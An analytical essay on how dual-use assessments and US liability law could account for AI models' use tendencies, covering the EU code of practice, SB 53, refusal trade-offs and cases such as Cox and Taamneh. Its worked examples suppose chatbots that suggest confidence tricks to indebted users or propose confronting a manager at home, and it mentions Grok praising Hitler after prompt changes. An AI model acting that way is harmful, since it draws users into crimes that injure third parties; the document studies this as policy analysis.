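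Rescorla's conclusion is about sophisticated users, but most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues recorded took little expertise, so restrictions may work better than the conclusion suggests. However, one skilled person can build a service for thousands of unskilled ones, as the uploaders on Civitai did, and customers of an "undressing" website don't have to install anything. How many casual users switch may therefore depend more on how easily they can find someone who runs an open-weight model than on how hard it is to run one themselves.

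Even if only some blocked users find other means at first, more may do so later. Suppose a closed model would allow 100 extra break-ins a month, and an open-weight model catches up after eight months. Restricting the closed model would prevent up to 800 break-ins in that time, but none afterwards unless defenders had used the delay to fix their systems. Removing carbon monoxide from British household gas had a more lasting benefit because the change was never reversed.

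## How dual-use assessments could take use tendencies into account

Records of misuse come too late for someone deciding whether to release a model, so governments have mostly tried to identify dangerous models by what they can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, used the term "dual-use foundation model" for broadly capable models that perform well, or that people could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health. Under this definition, a model's status depended on its capabilities, not on how many people would misuse it. Newer rules collect more evidence about use but still rely mainly on capability to decide which models are too risky.

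### A test from biology

In the United States, altering a bird flu virus so that it spreads between mammals counts as "dual use research of concern". *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes applying this category to language models. The usual definition, from a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, covers research whose results "could be directly diverted and/or pose a threat to public health", agriculture, the environment or national security. Grinbaum and Adomaitis prefer this definition to a looser sense of "dual use" that would include kitchen knives, since it would be strange to hold a knife maker responsible for a stabbing.

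An American biosecurity board divided dual-use biological research into seven types, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt to AI. The biological list includes work that makes vaccines less effective, and their AI equivalent is building models faster than anyone can develop watermarks and fact-checking tools. For work that lets a pathogen infect new species, their equivalent is a fall in costs that lets more people carry out attacks. This is close to an inviting tendency, but it concerns how many people could attack rather than how many would.

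They conclude that research on language models as a whole belongs in the category. This doesn't help a regulator distinguish one model from another, and they see much of the label's value as symbolic and political. The label would also be hard to enforce. The US government was able to freeze funding for the bird flu experiments until 2017, but the companies that build the leading models don't depend on public grants.

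### What the EU's code collects

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers each model separately and in far more detail. It is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the mandatory AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

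The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies only to the most advanced models. It lists many possible sources of risk. Some are capabilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and others are propensities, such as a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways". A third list combines affordances with facts about the model's release, including how the provider distributes it, how many people use it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. (The chapter's affordances are mostly things the model can use, such as software tools, whereas Klenk's are actions that an object makes possible for people.)

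The third list also includes "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model". This is the closest item in the chapter to *a*, the share of people who try. But a provider could address this item by counting known criminal groups, without asking whether its own product would lead anyone else to try misuse.

When providers decide whether a risk is acceptable, the emphasis shifts to capability. They normally sort each risk into tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and may add propensities or risk estimates. They must also consider their other findings, but the chapter does not specify how much weight to give a finding about likely use.

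Some common harms may fall outside the chapter. Providers always have to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images are only examples to consider when looking for further risks. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The misuse of Grok might well not qualify, since older image models could also undress people in photos.

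The chapter also lets a provider skip outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. A model can qualify if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences likely to increase the risk materially. A benchmark of hacking skill would not reveal that the new model was more inclined to suggest an attack to an undecided user. That change would affect whether the model qualifies only if the provider already knew about it and could foresee its effect.

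### What American rules ask for

The US guidance that comes closest to covering use tendencies is voluntary. The standards agency NIST publishes a framework for managing AI risks, which Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt to general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Under the framework, developers should document a system's purposes, its likely types of user, and the "likelihood and magnitude" of each good or bad effect, based on evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public reports of incidents. Barrett and colleagues add that developers should identify "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses". A developer who did all this thoroughly would have much of the information needed to estimate excess harm.

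California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is binding but covers much less. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the harm must arise from "a single incident". A million separate frauds of $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, but none would reach the threshold. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, which according to MultiState (2025) includes a threshold for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

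New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to the Californian law. Both laws now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require the same frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's financial regulator will have broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator may therefore be able to ask developers for more evidence about use. Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

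These state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. But none of these laws requires very much. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no law sets a safety standard that an advanced model must meet before release.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for anyone to know yet what the right rules are. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. For that purpose, evidence about how many people attempt misuse would be among the most valuable to collect, because outsiders have so little of it.

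### What a capability threshold misses

Suppose three companies each have a chatbot with a million users. The first two chatbots are equally capable, and each gives a would-be fraudster a 10% chance of success. The second also suggests money-making schemes, some of them confidence tricks, to people who mention debts. It leads 0.3% of its users to attempt fraud, compared with 0.1% for the first. The third is more capable but makes no such suggestions.

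| Chatbot | Share who try | Attempts | Chance of success | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second | 0.3% | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Third | 0.1% | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |

A capability test can't distinguish the first chatbot from the second, though the second leads to three times as many frauds. If a regulator set the threshold at a 20% chance of success, only the third would exceed it, even though the second does more harm.

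The gap is even wider for excess harm. If each company's users would have committed 50 frauds without a chatbot, the first company's chatbot adds 50 frauds and the second's adds 250, five times as many.

The 0.3% figure is invented. Nobody has published a comparison of how many people different chatbots draw into serious crime, and the true differences could be much smaller. A capability threshold also works better for some harms than others. A chatbot's suggestions would probably lead few people to make a pathogen, so most of that danger depends on whether the model would help someone succeed. For fraud, harassment and intimate images, the number of people who try could easily matter more.

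### What a fuller assessment would record

An assessment that covered use tendencies would record five things, only some of which a company can measure before it releases a model.

| What to record | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Excess harm, by type of use | The chance of success with and without the model | The number of attempts, and the harm they do |
| Defaults as shipped | What the product refuses and suggests | Any later changes to the settings |
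| Distribution | Price, identity checks, and whether people can download the model | The number of users, copies and resold accounts |
| Likely users | A forecast based on similar products | Who misuses it, as far as the company can detect |
| Defensive benefit | How well it finds software flaws or recognises scams | Flaws fixed and frauds prevented |

Assessors need to estimate excess harm separately for each type of use and compare it with a baseline. The EU's code already suggests studying what other models on the market can do. It also exempts a model from its security rules if an open-weight model is more capable, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

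Default behaviour is the easiest to measure, since a tester can send identical requests from an ordinary customer's account. Under the code, providers already give the AI Office their system prompt and a list of topics the model is meant to refuse, though the model may not always behave as intended. Many safety tests are run with the safeguards off to find the most a model can do. That is the right way to measure capability, but it can't show how the product responds to someone who is undecided. Products that other companies build on the same model need their own tests.

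Distribution affects *N*, the number of people with access. The company knows its distribution plans before release, but it may badly misjudge how popular the product will be.

A company could estimate the share of customers who attempt a harmful use by giving a new feature to a random group first. If the true shares were 0.1% without the feature and 0.3% with it, two groups of 10,000 would produce about 10 and 30 attempts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Groups of 1,000 would produce about one and three, from which the company could learn almost nothing. The company could miss some attempts, as long as it detected the same proportion in each group. As with a trial of warnings, the company should not run this experiment if it already expects serious harm.

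Defensive benefit is difficult to measure and easy to exaggerate. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe researchers who reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and gave "historical curiosity" as their motive. Late in the revision of their paper, they added that the work was critical to protecting public health. It may have been, but assessors need a baseline to judge a claimed benefit, just as they do to judge a claimed harm.

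### Weak predictions and self-reported evidence

Biologists have found it hard to predict misuse. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the official guidance was to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which was too vague to be much use in a laboratory. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a virus. Experts also disagree much more about the number of attackers than about their chance of success, as Murray and colleagues found for ransomware.

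However, some of the most useful parts of the assessment do not require a forecast. A tester can check what a chatbot suggests to people in debt without knowing how many will take its advice. When a company must forecast, it can give a range and commit in advance to what it will do if the forecast is wrong. The EU's code already asks providers to describe the conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. One such condition might be that more than 0.2% of users attempt fraud.

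This approach works only if the company can still change the product and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. Neither is true of an open-weight model that gives substantial help with a pathogen. Strict capability thresholds make sense for such models, and a company should not be able to avoid them by predicting that few users will want to kill people. Evidence about use should count if it shows that a model below the threshold is dangerous, but it should rarely be used to exempt a model above the threshold when the potential harm is catastrophic.

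Checking what companies report is harder. Each company has most of the evidence about attempts at misuse, and one that searches thoroughly could look worse in its report than a careless rival. Regulators would at least need to know how each company searches. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders which complains that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. According to Moses, California has created a scheme for accredited auditors, but no developer has to undergo an audit. To count attempts, an auditor would also need access to users' conversations, and many users would reasonably object to that.

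### The cost of refusals

If assessments find more use tendencies, companies may respond by making their models refuse more requests. That would also hinder security researchers who need to know how an attack works. Grinbaum and Adomaitis favour more oversight but warn against "overpolicing" language, because this makes models arbitrarily avoid important topics.

Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can block more honest users than fraudsters. Suppose the second chatbot gets a filter that blocks 90% of the 3,000 people attempting fraud but wrongly blocks 1% of the other 997,000 users. It blocks 2,700 would-be fraudsters and 9,970 honest users. If everyone it blocks gives up, it prevents 270 of the 300 frauds.

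The company could instead remove the suggestions that attracted the extra people. If attempts fell back to 1,000, this would prevent 200 frauds without refusing anyone. Adding the filter afterwards would prevent another 90 but cause nearly 10,000 wrongful refusals. That might be too many to accept for preventing fraud, though it would be well justified to prevent a pandemic. A company that measured only capability would not know that removing the suggestions could prevent fraud without wrongful refusals.

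Signatories of the code of practice recognise the value of methods that reduce a specific danger "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as reducing biological risks without unduly weakening medical uses. An assessment could support this aim by recording wrongful refusals alongside misuse, particularly when a model refuses requests from doctors, researchers and people who defend computer systems.

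### Safeguards as tools for censorship

Methods for preventing misuse also have harmful uses. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the techniques that make a model refuse to explain bomb-making can also make it withhold historical facts or political opinions. They describe three stages at which someone can do this. Filtering the training data has the deepest effect, because the model never learns the material, but it is expensive and usually requires training a new model. Further training on approved answers is cheaper, though users can sometimes get around it. The easiest method is to change the system prompt or add a filter that checks answers, but this leaves the model's knowledge intact.

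Governments and companies already try to influence how models answer. According to reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that it must refuse. About half of the questions to refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with. The changes were apparently made in Grok's system prompt, and after some of them Grok praised Hitler.

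These cases show that people use alignment methods for censorship, but not how much censorship the methods add. Governments censored the internet long before language models existed, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government could simply ban a model. But the methods plausibly add some censorship, because a government that can remove a few topics from a model keeps its help with medicine and programming, which a ban would take away. That may tempt some governments that would not have accepted that loss.

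Dual-use assessments could make this easier. Once a regulator routinely receives lists of what models refuse, a later government could add to them. Ball and Hackemann warn that officials could stretch the meaning of "harmful content", perhaps in the name of national security. One safeguard would be to limit assessments to harms that are already crimes and to require evidence of excess harm for each. But this depends on independent courts and would do little where criticising the government is a crime.

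Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they think models without safeguards would help criminals and endanger vulnerable users. They want companies to disclose more about how they align their models, at least to independent auditors. They also call for standard tests of what models suppress, covering many countries and kinds of information. Outsiders could run these tests without the provider's cooperation, which matters most when the provider or its government is the censor. Dual-use assessments could include these tests, since a model's default behaviour includes both what it wrongly withholds and what it wrongly provides.

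Their other main proposal, to preserve a variety of competing models, conflicts with preventing misuse. A user can try another chatbot if one will not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but so can a fraudster whom one chatbot refuses to help. The more choice there is, the less any one company's refusals achieve. The conflict is smallest for a few topics that nearly every company would refuse to help with anyway, such as making a virus more contagious.

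## When lawful uses excuse the maker of a tool

A company may know that some customers use its model for fraud and still deny responsibility because the model has many lawful uses. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this defence intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when the defence is persuasive, and use them to analyse generative AI.

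Lawful uses can excuse the maker of a tool only if they are connected with the harm, because good deeds do not usually excuse unrelated bad ones. Delivering a thousand parcels safely does not excuse a courier who hits a cyclist while reading a text message. The connection may be that the maker cannot prevent the harm without also depriving honest users, as with a model's ability to write good emails, or that it cannot tell which customers are dishonest. How far either is true depends on the feature. If a chatbot offers to draft a reminder to people who ignored a fake bank message, the company could remove that offer and leave honest users with nearly everything they had.

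### What liability would do to honest customers

Some American courts have refused to hold businesses liable for their customers' conduct because liability would push the businesses to police their customers or turn away innocent people. In the early 1900s, officials wanted telephone and telegraph companies to cut off suspected bookmakers. Several courts declined to hold the companies responsible, since a company responsible for its customers' conduct has to police it. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), when it held that an email provider was not liable for a defamatory message. In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, the California Supreme Court refused to make landlords liable for renting to gang members. It expected that landlords would otherwise turn away families whose ethnicity, clothes or teenage sons made them look like a risk.

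A chatbot company that had to pay for every fraud would probably read conversations more closely and refuse more people. The pressure to monitor could grow, because what counts as reasonable care depends partly on cost. Once video cameras became cheap, American courts began to find some property owners negligent for not installing them. AI has made it cheap to scan millions of conversations, so a duty to take reasonable care could turn into a duty to watch every user.

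This is a good argument against making companies police their customers, but some precautions don't require that. A company can stop its chatbot from suggesting confidence tricks to people in debt without knowing anything about them. The argument is also weaker when a company already investigates its users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Once their staff have found a fraudster, closing the account requires no further surveillance.

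### Responsibility for downstream software

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky's *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (2019) proposes a way to decide whether developers share responsibility for what other people do with their software. It adapts a method of Floridi's in which an analyst starts with the harm and works backwards through the people whose actions contributed to it. Sometimes the analyst should stop at the software and take it as given, just as nobody blames a paint manufacturer for a racist sign. In other cases the analyst should continue to its developers and consider whether they share responsibility.

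Wolf and colleagues give five features that help an analyst decide whether developers are responsible for how their software is used. Developers are more likely to be responsible if the software is risky or handles sensitive data. They are less likely to be responsible if the software is general-purpose, if it is close to the hardware (as a printer driver is), or if they know or control who will use it. Wolf and colleagues do not rank these features, and they accept that there may be others.

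So generality counts in favour of a model's maker, but other features can outweigh it. A chatbot is far from the hardware, often handles private information and can be risky. Whether software is general-purpose can also depend on how one describes it. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. Wolf and colleagues consider it quite specific and suggest that its slogan could have been "a chatbot talking to Internet users", but that slogan would also suit ChatGPT.

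Wolf and colleagues think that more control can make a company less responsible for harm, though people often assume the opposite. They give the example of a professor who writes hacking software to teach a class of security professionals. A professor who takes care to keep the software within the class makes damage less likely, and is less responsible for any that occurs than one who carelessly posts it on an open website.

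The first professor is less responsible only because they *used* the control, so the two views of control are compatible. A chatbot company that could close a known fraudster's account but leaves it open has not taken the equivalent precaution. Wolf and colleagues similarly argue that if one kind of spray paint proved especially useful for large-scale graffiti and its manufacturer did nothing to discourage this, the manufacturer might share the responsibility. Continuing control is a reason to hold a company responsible when it could use that control to prevent harm without an unreasonable burden and does not.

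### Copyright law from Sony to Cox

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping or inducing someone else's wrong. American courts apply different rules in different areas of law, and the best-known defence based on lawful uses comes from copyright. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the current rule in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), which builds on two earlier decisions.

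The first was *Sony v. Universal* in 1984. Film and television companies sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy their programmes. A lower court had found that the Betamax was not suitable for any substantial lawful use and that infringement was its main or most conspicuous use. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses", in particular recording a programme at home to watch later. A product passes this test if it is capable of substantial lawful uses, whatever share of its actual use is lawful. Almost any general-purpose model would pass.

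The second was *Grokster* in 2005, about two companies that distributed file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the companies had promoted it as a tool for infringing copyright. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducement, which means encouraging infringement through specific acts. As Justice Sonia Sotomayor later summarised the evidence, the companies had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, chosen not to filter out infringing files and earned more when people used the software more. The Court added that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough on its own to make them liable.

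Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony Music and other copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices that someone had used a particular connection to share music illegally. The copyright owners pointed out that Cox had disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

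On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it continues to serve customers it knows are infringing.

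Seven justices joined this opinion. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that they seem to have rejected a standard appeal courts had used for over 50 years, under which a company could be liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new limit. Sotomayor imagines a customer who tells Cox that another provider has just cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, Cox could sell him a connection without risking liability.

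The decision did not change vicarious liability, a separate copyright rule under which control does matter. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringers. An appeal court had already found that Cox did not profit directly, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case.

### Aiding and abetting

Most misuse of AI models has little to do with copyright. A scam victim would more likely accuse a model's maker of aiding and abetting the fraudster, and the Supreme Court has recently issued two unanimous decisions on what aiding and abetting requires.

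As Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) recounts, an attacker acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but still rejected the claim. To aid and abet, a company must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong and help it succeed. Courts weigh the company's knowledge together with the help it gave, so weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other.

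The companies had treated ISIS much like their other users, and the family had not alleged that ISIS used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court called the companies' failure to remove ISIS "passive nonfeasance", and the family could not identify any duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal purposes. The Court did not treat the recommendation algorithms as active help either, because the algorithms matched all kinds of content to whoever was likely to view it. Some lawyers dispute this last point, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* lists it among the Court's mistakes.

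The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied the same principles to guns. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they knew some dealers illegally supplied drug cartels and kept selling guns that would reach those dealers. The Court had "little doubt" that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But even when some misuse is inevitable, an ordinary merchant is responsible for a customer's crime only if the merchant also promotes it.

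The Court contrasted the gun manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy convicted of helping a doctor to supply narcotics illegally. Direct Sales sold the doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical doctor needed. It also gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after the authorities had warned it that it was supplying criminal doctors. The manufacturers sold through independent distributors and offered everyone the same terms, and Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law.

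Mexico also argued that the manufacturers designed and marketed guns to attract cartels. Colt, for instance, made a pistol with a picture of the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Mexico's argument was in effect a claim about a use tendency. The Court held that these design and marketing decisions "add nothing of consequence", because law-abiding customers might like the same guns. It did not need to decide whether the designs led cartels to buy more guns, or how many more.

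A federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) points out that Mexico therefore could not win merely by showing that the manufacturers were negligent, and had to prove that they were accomplices. The law does not cover AI companies. Technology Liberation Front's *A Section 230 for the “Makers” Movement* (2016) proposed giving other general-purpose technologies the kind of immunity that American websites have for what their users post. Without such immunity, an AI company that is not an accomplice could still face a claim of negligence or product liability.

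### A provider that keeps control of its model

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and chooses what it offers by default would not become an accomplice just by knowing in general that some users are fraudsters. A threat report describing fraud networks shows about as much awareness of crime as the gun manufacturers had.

Knowing about a particular fraudster is more serious. In *Cox*, Sotomayor would have applied the rules on aiding and abetting, but thought that Cox knew too little. The notices identified only an internet connection, so the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A chatbot company often knows more, because it can read the requests. If its staff discover that an account is writing messages that impersonate a bank, they know what the user is doing, even if they don't know the user's name.

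Suppose the company leaves the fraudster's account open. Sotomayor notes that under the common law, a court can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that harm is virtually certain. Her example is a person who hands over a gun, knowing that the recipient will shoot someone. A victim could argue that continuing to serve the account is similar. But in the Mexican case, the Court doubted that selling to known criminals on the same terms as everyone else could ever be enough for aiding and abetting. The company would face a much greater risk of liability if it gave the fraudster a discount or technical support.

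The family in *Taamneh* accused the platforms of failing to remove other people's material, but a chatbot writes the fraudulent message itself, so the company would find it harder than the platforms did to argue that it merely stood by. The victim would still have to prove that the company meant the fraud to succeed, and the fact that the chatbot helps everyone in the same way is poor evidence of that.

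The same difficulty arises with defaults. If the company added the offer of reminders to help sales teams, and makes it to everyone, it has not singled out fraudsters for help. The offer would look more like the pharmacy's sales methods if the company had designed it for fraudsters, or had started promoting it to them after learning that they were its main users.

### A provider that has released the weights

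An open-weight developer usually cannot close users' accounts or read their requests. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer, like a manufacturer that sells through independent distributors, will rarely know enough about any one fraudster to be an accomplice. Releasing the model is still a deliberate act, so a developer that advertised it to criminals could be liable for helping them.

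The table gives the likely result of each test for a provider with many lawful users. The first three rows apply only to copyright.

| Test | Model on the company's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to infringement | Not liable, because the model has substantial lawful uses | Not liable, for the same reason |
| Inducement | Liable if the company actively encourages infringement | Liable if the developer actively encourages infringement |
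| Vicarious liability | Possible, if the company can supervise users and profits directly from their infringement | Unlikely, because the developer can't supervise people who run their own copies |
| Aiding and abetting | Possible, if the company knowingly helps a wrongdoer and means the wrong to succeed | Harder to prove, because the developer rarely knows who the wrongdoers are |

The tests apply to what a company did, not to the model itself. In the earlier example, the gang that reposted a laboratory's translation model as a scam tool could be aiding and abetting the people who use it for fraud, while the laboratory probably would not be. A similar distinction was a weakness in Kroes and van de Poel's account of values, but it makes sense when a court has to decide who behaved badly.

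The way these tests treat control is harder to defend. A company that keeps a model on its servers can detect fraudsters and stop them, but what it learns can also become evidence against it. If it releases the weights, it can no longer stop anyone and is less likely to count as an accomplice. Wolf and colleagues would usually draw the opposite moral conclusion, since a developer who posts dangerous software for anyone to download has given up a precaution. They add that developers become less responsible as more people adapt the software and build it into other products. That seems reasonable for an ordinary translation model, but not for one that gives substantial help with a pathogen, because the developer could have foreseen the danger before release.

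### Why use tendencies carry little legal weight

None of these tests depends directly on excess harm. In the earlier example of three chatbots, the second led three times as many people to attempt fraud as the first, because of what it suggested. If both companies treat everyone alike and neither wants the frauds, neither is likely to be an accomplice. But a company could be an accomplice without causing any excess harm. If its staff coached a fraudster who would otherwise have got equally good help from a rival, they would still have taken part in the fraud.

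An enabling tendency is somewhat relevant to aiding and abetting, because courts consider, among other factors, how much help the defendant gave. An uplift study could provide evidence of this. However, in *Taamneh* the Supreme Court criticised the appeal court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of on whether the companies had culpably taken part in the attack. Proof that a model doubles a fraudster's chance of success would probably not be enough without evidence about the company's state of mind.

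A use tendency may be evidence of that state of mind. Suppose the second company tests its suggestions on a random group of customers, finds that they triple attempts at fraud, and keeps them because the new users pay for subscriptions. A jury might conclude that the company was more than indifferent to the fraud. The company could reply that it wanted the subscriptions and not the crimes, and since *Taamneh* that argument might well succeed. A company that never ran the experiment would have an even easier defence. Legal tests that depend on what a company knew can therefore discourage companies from finding out what their defaults do.

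Both decisions on aiding and abetting interpreted federal statutes, so state courts may apply the doctrine differently to ordinary fraud. In the Mexican case, Justice Jackson left open whether the same business practices could be enough for liability under other laws.

Courts could also judge a company's precautions instead of its intentions. In *AI and Copyright Law*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a University of Texas law professor proposes this for models that produce copies of protected works. The professor argues that companies held liable for every infringing output would block too much, because they receive only part of the benefit that lawful uses bring to society. The professor also argues that requiring companies only to respond to individual complaints would be too weak, because they can design the system differently from the start. The professor would instead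 require reasonable design precautions, a negligence standard that copyright law lacks. Another contributor prefers to hold users responsible, and compares AI to photocopiers and word processors.

Under the professor's standard, a company could not escape liability just by showing that its tool has lawful uses. It would have to show how much of the value of those uses a precaution would destroy. The standard might excuse a company for not adding a filter that wrongly refuses thousands of honest users, but not for leaving in suggestions that honest users would hardly miss.

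## When a model's design counts as a legal defect

Product liability law requires makers and sellers to pay for injuries caused by defective products, and claimants do not have to prove intent to harm. A design defect is a design flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous in law. Makers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), an American appeal court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in crashes, even though crashing is not an intended use of a car.

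A use tendency therefore matters more in a design-defect claim than in a claim of aiding and abetting. If a company's own experiment shows that a default leads more customers to attempt violence, the result is direct evidence of a danger, whether or not the company welcomed it. Not running the experiment is also a weaker defence here, because a court can hold a company responsible for risks it should have discovered.

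### Two tests for a defective design

American states use two main tests for design defects, and some use both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A chair that collapses under a person of normal weight fails this test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases where everyday experience tells jurors how safe a product should be. Most jurors would expect a chatbot not to encourage an assault, but they probably have no settled expectation about how often it should notice a customer lying about why they want something.

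Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The parties usually argue about whether there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could have offered at an acceptable cost while keeping most of the product's usefulness. Many states require the claimant to identify one. But in California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant has had to show only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

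This comparison resembles excess harm but uses a different baseline. In the earlier example of three chatbots, the second added 250 frauds compared with its users having no chatbot, while removing its suggestions would have prevented 200. The smaller figure is the relevant one in a dispute about that design, because the alternative is a chatbot without the suggestions.

However, most fraud victims could not use product liability. It covers injury to people and damage to property, and American courts generally do not extend it to someone who has only lost money. A scam victim would usually need another basis for a claim, such as consumer-protection law. Product liability best fits physical harm, which is partly why most of the prominent lawsuits concern deaths.

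### Causation through someone else's crime

A claimant must also prove that the defect caused the injury. When a third person deliberately commits a crime, the maker will argue that the criminal's choice was the real cause. American courts often accept this argument. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of American law, a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a company that sells a lock that any key will open can't avoid liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar.

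The claimant still has to show that the injury would probably not have happened without the defect. Suppose a chatbot's suggestions raise the number of assaults by its users from 100 to 300. If nothing more is known about a particular victim, there is a two in three chance that the suggestions caused the assault, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the suggestions raise the number from 100 to 150, the chance is only one in three, and all 150 victims could lose their cases even though the suggestions caused 50 of the assaults. A feature has to more than double the number of injuries before statistics alone can meet the standard. American courts have reasoned similarly about toxic chemicals.

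Chat logs can provide better evidence in individual cases. They may show that a user arrived with a plan, or that the idea first appeared in the chatbot's reply. This makes a model's tendency to invite harmful use somewhat easier to prove in court than in a survey, at least for users whose chat logs still exist.

### A default and a capability

In an earlier example, an employee furious with a manager asked a chatbot for help. Suppose the chatbot suggests confronting the manager at home and offers to find the address. The employee accepts, goes there and attacks the manager.

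The manager would have a good argument that this default was defective. An ordinary person would not expect such a suggestion, and the company could have had the chatbot suggest a formal complaint instead, while barely inconveniencing honest users. The company might reply that anyone could find the address elsewhere. That would weaken a claim that the chatbot made the attack easier, but not a claim that the employee had never thought of going there until the chatbot suggested it. The company would have a stronger defence if the logs showed that the employee had already decided to go.

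Suppose a robber uses the chatbot to write fluent messages posing as a buyer, lures someone selling a watch to a meeting and injures them. The seller would struggle to identify a reasonable alternative design, because a model that wrote badly would be less useful to everyone and one that refused to arrange meetings would block thousands of ordinary sales. Even if the robbery was foreseeable and the model made it easier, the design would probably pass the risk-utility test.

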